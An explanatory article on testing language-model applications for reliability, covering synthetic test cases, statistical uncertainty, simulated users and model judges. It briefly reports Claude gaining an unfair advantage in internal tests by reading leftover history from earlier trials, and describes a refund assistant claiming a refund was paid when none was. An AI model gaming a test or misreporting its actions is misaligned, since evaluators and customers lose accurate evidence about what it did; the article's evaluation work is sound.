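# Adversarial test sets for language model reliability, and how synthetic test data creates false confidence

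## What a reliability test measures and where its cases come from

A reliability test for a language model application is a set of prepared situations that a team runs through the application to estimate how often it will fail in use. A language model is a program that answers text with text. Companies build these models into products that answer customers, search documents and take actions such as paying refunds. The same product can handle a request correctly once and get it wrong the next time, so trying it once by hand gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

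In engineering, reliability has a standard definition as the ability of a thing to do what its users require, without failing, over a stated time and in stated conditions (ISO/IEC TS 5723, cited by a group of Princeton researchers in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, where they say that anyone who claims an AI product is reliable has to define failure, state the operating conditions, and document the evidence. They define failure broadly, so an assistant that reaches the right answer through an unauthorised action or a privacy breach has failed.

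The whole deployed application has to be reliable. This application, called the system under test, consists of the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its filters. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong, although no single component appears to have broken. A test of the model alone would miss this failure.

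Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a better model does not guarantee a more reliable system. The Princeton group ran 14 models, released between early 2024 and late 2025, more than 500 times on benchmarks, which are shared test sets for comparing models. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but reliability rose only marginally. The group measured reliability by whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with changed conditions, and can recognise when it is likely to fail.

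### From a test case to a release decision

A reliability pipeline is the repeatable process that runs test cases through the system, marks the answers, and reports the result or blocks a release. In an invented example, the system being tested is a shop's refund assistant, which reads a customer's message, looks up the order and the refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or hands the customer to staff.

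Each test case for the refund assistant consists of the customer's message, the order record as it stood at the time, and the correct result, such as a refund of £40. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, recommends that a case be clear enough for two experts in the field, working separately, to reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes.

The system then answers, perhaps over several turns. Anthropic's engineers call each attempt a trial and distinguish its transcript, the full record of messages and tool calls, from its outcome, the state of the world afterwards. The refund assistant might write that the money is on its way when the payment records show no refund. Each trial also needs a clean start. In some internal tests, the engineers saw their model, Claude, gain an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier trials.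 Because answers vary between runs, one trial per case can make a system look more reliable than it is. A system with a 75% chance of success on each attempt succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

The team then marks the results. When the correct result is a plain fact, a short program can check it, for example by comparing the payment record with the expected £40. When marking requires judgement, such as deciding whether the assistant explained a refusal clearly, teams often use a judge, a language model that marks the system's answers against written criteria. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* recommends treating the judge's mark as another prediction that may be wrong, and sending uncertain or high-impact cases to people.

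The pipeline combines the marks, usually into a pass rate, which loses information. Two systems can both succeed 70% of the time even if one fails on the same identifiable cases in every run, which the team can repair or block, and the other fails on different cases each time. A pass rate also gives a badly formatted reply the same weight as a wrong payment. When the Princeton researchers went through transcripts from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

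Last, somebody decides whether to release the system. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, rejects a single pass mark for all applications, since a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. The decision may also depend on more than one number. GitHub wanted to use a language model to reduce false alarms from its scanner for passwords and keys that programmers leave in their code. Missing a real key is worse than raising a needless alert, so the team allowed a version to advance only if the share of real keys it caught did not fall below a minimum set beforehand. The chosen version met that minimum and removed 95% of false alarms on the test data. GitHub treated this as grounds for a controlled trial in production, not as proof of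 how the system would behave there.

### Why teams test on cases that nobody sent

Ideally, the test cases would come from the people who will use the system. Often they cannot, so teams use synthetic test data, which consists of cases that a language model or a program has written or altered.

Before launch, a team has no logs to draw test cases from. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, recommend synthetic cases for this period, so that the team can begin studying failures before it has enough traffic. Where logs exist, they may contain names, addresses and card details that should not go into a test set. Synthetic cases can also cover rare events. A shop might wait months for a customer who disputes two identical orders placed under two names, but a model can write fifty such cases in a minute.

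Cost also affects where test cases come from. *YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source program that writes test questions from documents. For each of seven subjects, it produced a question set in under five minutes for less than two dollars. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends putting volume ahead of quality and preferring many automatically marked questions to a few marked by hand. The company's engineering guide gives somewhat different advice, describing 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures as a great start. The two recommendations suit different purposes, since a few real failures will expose a large defect early on, while measuring a small change takes many more cases.

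Researchers also use synthetic data when they build benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Language models had generated items for 31.2% of them, and 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size.

### Four kinds of synthetic test data

The label covers four ways of making a case, and they differ in how much of the real world gets into it.

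The easiest way to get test cases is to describe the application to a model and ask for them. Husain and Shankar warn that an unstructured request like this produces generic, repetitive queries. They recommend first naming the ways requests vary. For a customer support bot, these might be the type of issue, the customer's mood, and whether the contact is new or a follow-up. The team writes 20 combinations by hand, has a model extend the list, and in a separate step has the model turn each combination into a message. The results are more varied, but the categories are still the team's guesses about its customers. The method works worst in areas the model knows poorly. AI Evals FAQ's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) lists legal filings, medical records, less-documented languages and underrepresented groups of users among the problem areas.

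A team with a body of documents can have a model write test cases from them. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) did this for systems that look up documents before answering. They gave a model one document at a time, asked for questions answerable from that document, along with the answers, and collected 100 pairs for each of four document collections. YourBench adds filters by requiring the model to quote the passage behind each answer, discarding questions whose quotations do not closely match the source, and then merging near-duplicates. Annotators who checked about 2,000 of the remaining questions judged about 85% of them valid. No filter changes the fact that the model writes its question with the answer in front of it, whereas a customer asks because he does not have the answer. Van Elburg and colleagues found that real users' questions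 were often more general or even vague.

To make altered copies, a program or a model takes a recorded case and rewords the message, adds spelling mistakes, or changes one detail, such as the customer's age. IMDA suggests growing a test set from a small seed set when good data is scarce. GitHub used failure patterns it had seen in real code to build cases with decoy passwords and missing context. This kind is the closest of the four to real use, but twenty copies of one complaint still cover only one complaint. An alteration can also change the correct answer without anyone noticing. For example, moving the delivery date back by a week may make a valid refund claim invalid.

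Testing an assistant in conversation requires something to reply to it, and a simulated user is a language model that plays this human role. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes one way to base simulated users on real conversations. A model reads a real conversation and extracts the user's goal. The simulated user then writes each message based on that goal and the conversation so far, and the assistant replies in turn. The goal is the only part of the new conversation that comes from a real person.

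| Kind of case | What comes from real use | What the generator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Written from a prompt alone | Only what the team knows and puts in the prompt | The situation, the wording, often the correct answer |
| Written from real documents | The facts, the vocabulary, an answer that people can check | The question, and the choice of what to ask about |
| Altered copy of a real case | The situation and most of the wording | The alteration |
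| Conversation with a simulated user | The user's goal, if a real conversation provided it | Every message from the user, including when to argue and when to give up |

### How a good score misleads

The numbers in this example are invented. A language model wrote 400 test cases for the refund assistant from 20 templates, with 20 cases per template. Each template fixes a situation, such as a customer returning a damaged item after the deadline, and the model varies the product, the price and the phrasing. The assistant passed 388 of the 400 cases, or 97%. The team also has 50 neutral cases from a trial with real customers. "Neutral" means that nobody has added a pressure. A pressure is a condition that makes correct behaviour harder, such as a false claim about what the policy allows.

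A manager sees 97% and concludes that about three refund requests in a hundred will go wrong. That may turn out to be true, but the 400 cases do not support it. False confidence is belief in a lower failure rate than the test evidence supports. It has three sources, and a team can remove one and still have the other two.

The cases may be unrepresentative. Someone chose the 20 templates, and the pass rate depends on that choice. Suppose one in five real customers asks about a gift somebody else paid for, and no template covers gifts. The assistant could mishandle every such request and still score 97%. As Husain and Shankar point out, a team cannot learn from synthetic data how common a failure is in production, because the team or its generator decided how often each situation would appear. Cases can also cover the right situations but be tidier than real requests. GitHub's engineers note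 that when test conditions differ from production, a strong score may simply reflect an easier problem.

The marking may be wrong. Some airline tasks in τ-bench are impossible on purpose, such as a request to change a ticket that the rules do not allow to be changed, and the correct response is to refuse. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that a program that returned empty replies passed those tasks and so 38% of the airline set, more than an assistant built on GPT-4o. They attribute this to the design of the tasks as well as the scoring, but either way the program got credit for work it did not do. The same mistake could affect the refund assistant. If the check looks only at whether money left the account, an assistant that crashes will pass every case in which it should have refused. Marking errors can also lower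 a score, which wastes effort but does not create false confidence. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, then 95% after the company's staff corrected faults in the marking and the tasks and gave the model a less restrictive set-up.

Finally, the sample may not support the conclusion drawn from it, even when the cases are realistic and the marks correct. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The refund assistant's 97% measures accuracy on the test questions. The manager wants to know its accuracy across the wider population, which is an estimate and needs a margin of error. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty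 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Templates make that margin wider than it looks. The usual formula assumes that each case is drawn independently, but cases from the same template are related. An assistant that misreads the rule on damaged goods will probably misread it in most of the 20 cases that depend on it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that when scores within a group move together perfectly, the whole group counts as a single observation. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, accounting for the groups made the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, about three times as large. The 400 refund cases could therefore provide as much evidence as 400 independent observations or as little as 20, depending on how alike the cases within each template are. Writing another 4,000 from the same templates would hardly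 help, since the test would still cover only 20 situations.

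## Checking whether model-written test cases are easier than real ones

A team can read through 400 generated test cases and discard the broken ones without learning whether the rest are as hard as what customers will send. Reviewers can spot an ambiguous question or a wrong answer, but they rarely notice that a case is too easy, because easy cases usually look clear and well written. To find out, the team has to run the system on both generated and human-written cases and compare the scores.

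### The same two tests, written by people and by a model

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares model-written versions of two reading tests with the human-written originals. Both tests use Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as subtracting one figure in a passage from another. Both also include lightly edited versions of their own items. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. An edited version adds the guitar to the losses, so he can no longer play it afterwards. A model gets credit for a group of these versions only if it answers all of them correctly, which makes it hard to succeed by matching words.

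The generator was GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024. The instructions written for human workers made poor prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones that split the task into steps. The model produced eight questions per passage, and the researchers kept the first that passed a series of automatic filters. One of them then checked samples by hand against the original guidelines. With the final prompts, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. The DROP prompt had reached 100% on the 16 examples used to tune it, so checking only a handful of cases can overstate how often the generator produces valid questions.

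Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students then compared human and generated items and chose the one that better met the specification. They chose the generated item more often than the human one in five of six categories, though sometimes narrowly (35.5% to 32.3% for CondaQA questions) and with many ties. In the sixth, DROP's edited questions, they preferred the human versions by 34.4% to 18.8%. Gill and colleagues think the model did well because it followed the guidelines closely, while human writers interpreted them more loosely and added touches of their own.

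To compare difficulty, the researchers kept only generated items that one of them had judged valid and for which at least two of three paid annotators agreed on the answer. They then tested five models on both versions. The DROP scores below include partial credit for answers that overlap the correct one. The CondaQA scores are the percentage of bundles in which the model answered every question correctly.

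| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA bundles, human | CondaQA bundles, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

Every model scored much higher on the generated DROP questions than on the originals. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored 74.3 on the original questions and 90.9 on the generated ones. The CondaQA results were less uniform. Accuracy on single questions rose for all five models, but Meta's Llama rose only from 81.0 to 81.4, and its accuracy on whole bundles fell by almost 15 points. Llama ranked first of the five on the human-written bundles and last on the generated ones, so a team that used the generated bundles to choose a model would have rejected the one that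 did best on the original test.

These numbers have two limitations. Only 44 generated bundles passed the filters, so each counts for more than two percentage points, and chance may explain part of the change in ranking. The human DROP sample was also unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, which is close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. The comparison is still reasonable because the generator worked from the same passages as the human sample, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which human questions are used. The CondaQA sample did not have this problem.

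The generator is also more than two and a half years old, and newer models can write harder questions, so the study is weak evidence about how large the gap would be with a current generator. It is much better evidence that valid test items can still be easier than real ones. The generated items had passed a manual check and experts often preferred them, but they were still easier for most models. Easy cases are a particular problem for a test meant to find weaknesses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, points out that attacks that most models resist reveal little about the differences between strong ones.

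### Why generated cases tend to be easy

A language model writes by choosing likely continuations, so its output tends to be typical. If a team asks for a complaint about a late parcel, the model will usually produce a customer who gives the order number, describes the problem and requests a refund. Some real customers write about two orders at once and get one of the dates wrong. Each such oddity is rare, so the model seldom produces it, but together they may make up a good part of real traffic.

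Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, studied privacy tests that guess whether a text was in a model's training data from how predictable the text is to that model. One such test rated a training text as more likely to be training data than a human-written outside text 66% of the time. When Llama 3.1 wrote the outside texts, the figure dropped to 20%. The tested model was not Llama, yet Llama's text was usually more predictable to it than text from its own training data. This is only indirect support for the idea that model-written test cases are easier, because predictable text does not necessarily make an easy test case.

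Repetition adds to the problem. The refund assistant's 400 cases came from 20 templates of 20 cases each, and a standard formula shows how many independent cases they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number per template, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a template are. It is 0 if knowing one result doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if cases from the same template always have the same result. With ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 400 cases give about as much information as 38 independent cases.

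With 400 independent cases, the 95% interval around the 97% pass rate is about 95% to 98%. With effectively 38, it is about 86% to 99%, so the true failure rate on requests of this kind could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Writing ten times as many cases from the same 20 templates raises the effective number only from 38 to 40. Spreading the original 400 cases over 200 templates, two per template, raises the effective number to about 267.

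The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but a team can estimate ρ from its own results. The refund assistant failed 12 cases. If all 12 came from one template, ρ would be about 0.6, and if they came from 12 different templates, it would be about zero. The estimate is rough with so few failures, so it makes sense to try several values.

More varied wording does not necessarily mean that a test covers more varied knowledge. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchMaker, a program that writes multiple-choice tests from a short description of what to test. Two of its techniques for adding variety gave a mathematics test a clearly richer vocabulary. The researchers also measured whether the questions tested different knowledge, by looking at which models got which questions right. That measure rose only from 0.365 to 0.366.

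Model-written tests can also miss failures when the generator is related to the system under test, because the two can share blind spots. Suppose the same model writes the refund cases and runs the refund assistant, and it wrongly counts the return period from the day of purchase when the policy counts from delivery. Its cases will list the wrong answer as correct, the assistant will make the same mistake, and the test will record a pass. If the model has no information about gift receipts, it won't write cases about them or handle them well.

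The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In Gill and colleagues' results, the three models from OpenAI, which also made the generator, gained on the generated CondaQA bundles, and the two from other companies did not. That fits the explanation, but on DROP all five gained by similar amounts. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) looked for the effect in 62,899 model-written documents made for testing library-cataloguing software. Four language models sorted the documents by subject, and none was consistently better at documents from its own family, with differences ranging from 5 points worse to 3 points better. However, sorting documents by subject is a forgiving task, and the generator was given the subject in its instructions, so it had little chance of getting the answer wrong.

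Using a generator from a different company is still a sensible precaution, but it won't remove the problem entirely. Naseh and Mireshghallah found that machine-written text looked familiar even to models that had not written it.

### Asking a model whether the cases are hard

Human-written cases take time and money to produce, so one shortcut is to ask a language model to rate the generated ones instead. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *CHIMERA* for a set of science and mathematics problems written mainly by GPT-5. They compared these problems with similar ones by Gemini 3 Pro and with problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by people. Two other models ranked sets of three problems, one from each source, with the sources hidden. First place earned three points and last place one.

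Both judges ranked the human problems lowest on average. One gave them 1.14 points, compared with 2.67 for GPT-5's problems and 2.20 for Gemini's. The other gave them 1.30, compared with 2.53 for GPT-5's and 2.18 for Gemini's. Yet one small model solved 37.5% of the CHIMERA problems and only 7.3% of those in Humanity's Last Exam. These solve rates are only loosely comparable, because the two collections cover different mixes of subjects and CHIMERA is meant for training, not testing. The judges were also ranking overall quality, including clarity and depth of reasoning, so their ranking may have been right by those criteria. But a team that used it to judge difficulty would have been badly misled.

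CHIMERA shows that a newer generator can write problems that a small model often fails. The same small model solved between 76% and 88% of the problems in four older synthetic collections. But a low score can also mean that the answer key is wrong, and in CHIMERA only language models checked the answers. Mistakes in the test made BenchMaker's hardest mathematics questions look harder than they were. The error rate on those questions fell from 63% to 52% when Yuan and colleagues added two steps that corrected faulty questions and answers.

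Asking a model directly how difficult problems are works no better. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, gave GPT-4o the titles of 21 hard problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, and had it write 385 new hard problems. When they asked it to label the new problems easy, medium or hard, it labelled 384 medium and one hard. It had labelled 321 of 385 real hard problems easy. These labels are probably poor evidence that the generated problems were harder than the real ones, since GPT-4o agreed with the site's labels on only about 38% of 1,825 problems. Tabib and Deedar had removed the numerical limits on input size, an important clue to difficulty that people using the site can see, which made the task harder for GPT-4o. They did not measure how difficult the 385 new problems were.

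Yuan and colleagues measured each question's actual difficulty by how often a group of models got it wrong. For a general-knowledge test, the difficulty level they requested from the generator had almost no relation to actual difficulty, with a correlation of 0.021 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Asking the generator to rate its finished questions raised the correlation to 0.089. Having the generator attempt each question several times, and counting how often its answers disagreed with the key, gave a much higher but still imperfect correlation of 0.415.

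### Where generated tests have agreed with human ones

Some generated tests track human-written ones well, especially when the generator works from real documents. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) took passages from 12 existing question-answering datasets and had models write new questions about them. They then compared how a range of models ranked on the new questions and on the human-written ones. For multiple-choice questions from a mix of five generators, the rank correlation was 0.91, so the two tests put the models in nearly the same order. For open-ended questions, which are closer to what most products handle, the correlation was 0.61.

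The results depended heavily on which model generated the questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Several generators included so much detail that they seem to have given away part of the answer, and longer questions tended to inflate scores. (In Gill and colleagues' CondaQA data, the generated questions were shorter than the human ones, averaging 18 words to 27, so length alone does not predict which questions are easier.) Majurski and Matuszek reviewed 120 questions generated from textbooks and found 9 that were not fully accurate. A language model had also lightly rewritten most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage. This made the human set partly machine-written, which may have increased its agreement with the generated set.

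BenchMaker gives a similar result without any source documents. Across 12 models, scores on its general-knowledge test had a correlation of 0.967 with scores on MMLU-Pro, an established test of the same kind. The correlation was 0.850 for a test made by simply prompting the model for questions.

Bommarito tested Majurski and Matuszek's claim on different material, using 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can sort and search them. The models' ranking on SHELF's generated documents correlated at 0.87 with their ranking on passages from real books, and at 0.77 with their ranking on real catalogue records. The intervals were wide, at 0.61 to 0.98 and 0.43 to 0.96. Scores were lower on the real texts. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.88 out of 1 when trained and tested on SHELF, but 0.51 on the books and 0.56 on the records.

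Part of the reason is that the generated documents gave away their subject more often. Within the first 200 words, 19.1% of them named their subject category, compared with 6.1% of the book passages. Generated refund cases could easily have the same fault. A generator that has just read the policy may write that an item is "outside the 30-day return window", whereas a customer would write that she got it some time before Easter and it has only now stopped working.

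These results give reasonable support for using generated tests to compare models, but little support for using them to estimate a failure rate. The ranked models differed widely in ability, and almost any sensible test will put a very weak model below a very strong one, so high correlations tend to hide how poorly a test may separate similar models. A team deciding on a release usually has to compare two versions of the same system that differ by a few points, and a test that ranks 12 assorted models correctly can still get that comparison wrong.

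*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a product team needs. Its test cases are based on logs from business systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. In some cases, two of the documents contradict each other, and the system should point this out. The logs contained only 27 such conflicts, so the researchers had a model create 282 more by altering facts in real passages. On average, 13 models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic conflicts were slightly harder, if anything, which is the opposite of what Gill and colleagues found. This may be because the generator altered real material instead of inventing whole cases.

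Twenty-seven cases are too few to support Miao and colleagues' conclusion that natural and synthetic conflicts are equally difficult. A model that recognises 10 of 27 conflicts has a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 56%. The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but a small sample can miss a real difference. The p-value also comes from comparing the averages of the 13 models, so it does not reflect how much the result might change with another 27 conflicts. Miao and colleagues also ran a proper equivalence test, but it allowed a difference of up to 20 percentage points, more than half the recognition rate. The two kinds did differ clearly in how often the models' answers stayed faithful to the documents, at 82.7% for natural conflicts and 68.4% for synthetic ones.

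### Calibrating against human-written cases

A team has to check its own cases, because neither published results nor a model's opinion can establish whether a particular generator writes easier cases than a particular product's real ones. Between 20 and 50 human-written cases are enough to reveal a large problem. The refund team already has 50 from its trial with real customers. A team with none can ask support staff to write some from requests they remember, before seeing any generated ones.

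For each human-written case, somebody writes down the facts: the order record, what the customer wants, the rule that applies and the correct result. The generator receives these facts without the customer's message and writes its own message, so the two versions differ only in how the customer puts the request. People should check that the correct result holds for both versions. They should also mark the answers themselves, because an automated judge may make more mistakes on one version than on the other, and they should do so without knowing which version each answer came from. The model being tested should answer each case several times, because its answers vary.

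The first measure of relative difficulty is the average gap in pass rate. Suppose the refund assistant passes 80% of runs on the 50 human cases and 92% on their generated counterparts. If the gap has a standard deviation of 35 points across situations, which is typical, the 95% interval for the average gap is about 2 to 22 points. The generated cases are probably easier, but the size of the gap is uncertain. With only 20 situations, the interval would run from about −4 to 28, and the team could not be sure which set was easier. It would be a mistake to subtract 12 points from the 97% and present 85% as the corrected figure.

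The team can also check whether the same situations are hard in both versions by correlating the pass rates. With only 30 situations, the estimate is imprecise, and a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.90. Correlation also doesn't detect a uniform difference in difficulty. If the pass rate for every situation were exactly 12 points higher in the generated version than in the human one, the correlation would still be 1.

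To compare rankings, the team needs several versions of the system, such as the current one, the proposed one, one with a cheaper model and one with older instructions. Few teams have enough versions for a precise answer. With six, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.98, which is nearly useless. Bommarito had the same problem comparing model rankings on two of SHELF's tasks, where the correlation was 0.45 for the first nine models and 0.815 for the full set of 24. For a small team, it is more useful to check whether the human cases and the generated ones favour the same version in the one comparison it cares about.

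None of this will reveal situations that the generator omits, because the human cases supplied the situations. Counting how many of the 50 real cases fit none of the 20 templates would help find them. If one customer in five asks about a gift and no template covers gifts, around ten of the 50 should be unmatched.

Generated cases that prove easier can still be useful. Gill and colleagues suggest using them as cheap, large-scale checks of basic behaviour and relying on human-written cases for unusual and complicated situations. The team can also give the generator real messages to alter, or try another generator, and then repeat the comparison, since a result for one generator and prompt may not hold for another. In either case, it should report the two scores separately, with their uncertainty. For the refund assistant, it would report 97% on 400 generated cases from 20 templates, equivalent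 to about 38 independent cases if ρ is 0.5, and 80% on 50 real cases. It would also report that the generated versions of those 50 were easier by between 2 and 22 points.

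## Checking simulated users and automated judges against people

A test made of whole conversations also uses a language model as a simulated user, to write the customer's replies, and often uses one as a judge, to mark the result. Either one can distort the score even when the situation and the correct outcome come from real records. To measure the distortion, a team has to put people in the same role and compare the results.

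### The same tasks with people and with simulated users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and shop customer-service tasks. Each task has a script that tells the customer what to ask for, and a program checks afterwards whether the booking or order records are correct. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people take that role on 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The assistant always ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so only the customer changed.

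The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% at best. A team that tested only with the most favourable simulated user would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, but would get about 36 with these people.

The simulated customers wrote differently from the human ones, mostly in ways that help an assistant. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of people's messages. People often sent three words or fewer (29.0% of messages), which GPT-4o almost never did (1.0%). People also gave out information more slowly. In a task about returning an air purifier, one participant typed only a name and a postcode, ran into an error, and took eight turns to finish. Asked for the same details, GPT-4o answered in full sentences,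 added that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included an average of 4.8 details such as order numbers and email addresses in each message, compared with 2.6 for people, so an assistant talking to it seldom has to ask for missing information.

Zhou and colleagues counted these habits by matching words and patterns. They did not vary the habits one at a time, so it is unclear which of them raised the success rate.

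A simulated user can make a test harder without being more realistic. Four of the 31 models had special training to imitate users or human speech, and the assistant succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated script. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. On the study's 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the four models scored between 46.9 and 67.2, the best general-purpose model scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike, so a team can't assume that a newer model will simulate users more realistically.

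The index gives a lot of weight to how the customer talks, which matters for a reliability test only if it changes the result. GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for conversational style. But when Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the assistant's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between different groups of people. By that measure, GPT-4o was nearly as good a stand-in as a second group of people. With HumanLike-7B, one of the specialised models, the success rate differed from the rate with people by 22 points.

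### An error that changes direction

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users can make scores too high or too low. A team therefore can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount. The researchers chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, which they set by counting how many times GPT-4o succeeded in five runs as both customer and assistant. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer.

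The assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants, compared with 50.0% in the simulated runs. That modest difference combines two larger ones in opposite directions. On tasks that had succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs, the success rate with people was 39.0%. On tasks that had failed in every simulated run, the success rate with people was 30.8%.

The second of these results is probably partly an artefact of how the tasks were chosen. A task with a true success rate of 25% will fail five times in a row about 24% of the time, so selecting tasks that failed five times includes some that were unlucky and would do better on a repeat with any customer. The fall from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way. The assistant succeeded on about 68% of all the shop tasks, so chance alone should have raised the figure, if anything. However, there were only three tasks at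 each level. Because adversarial test sets are hard on purpose, a team using one shouldn't assume that the simulated score is too high or too low until it has checked.

The choice of simulated user can also change the score. Seshadri and colleagues tested one assistant on all 115 shop tasks with four different models as the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They note that the newer model's training data may have included the tasks. Whatever the reason, a team that upgrades its simulated user between two tests could record a nine-point improvement without changing the assistant.

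A single simulated user also represents some groups of people better than others. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

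Both studies are limited because the people in them were acting out somebody else's request. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the customer alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%. Real customers do misunderstand things and leave things out, and a good assistant has to cope with that. But a paid participant can also fail a task by skipping a line of the script, whereas somebody who actually wants two items refunded is less likely to forget one. The assistant might therefore do somewhat better with real customers than with these participants.

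### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Prompting a simulated user to behave more like a person can make it a worse substitute for one. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and emotional language became rarer even though the prompt asked for it. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

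Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, asking GPT-4o only to limit its polite phrases. Eleven of the 18 tasks then moved to a different difficulty level. Agreement with people improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but worsened for the other groups. With five runs per task, some of these changes are surely due to chance.

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) bases each simulated user on a specific real person. GPT-4o read chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and wrote profiles of 7,275 users. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as leaving out final punctuation, with examples from that person's messages. A simulated user with the profile then pursued the goal of a real conversation, and a judge compared the two conversations on five traits. Across 600 conversations, the share of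 traits that matched rose from 24.2% without a profile to 45.3% with one.

That is a real gain, but the overall average is raised by technical knowledge, which matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four traits, which cover style, mood, pacing and how people share information, the average rose from about 7% to 33%, which still leaves about two thirds unmatched. The judge was also GPT-4o, the model that had written the profiles and played both the user and the assistant. Human readers might judge the matches differently.

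Zhu, Tan and colleagues also gave randomly chosen profiles to six simulated users on τ-bench. On average, the assistant's success fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks, which they interpret as the realistic difficulty that cooperative simulated users leave out. But with gpt-oss-20b as the simulated user, success on shop tasks fell by 15.5 points, and the researchers found that this model ignores the messages that carry the profile. Without that model, the average fall is 5.3 points on airline tasks and 1.1 on shop tasks.

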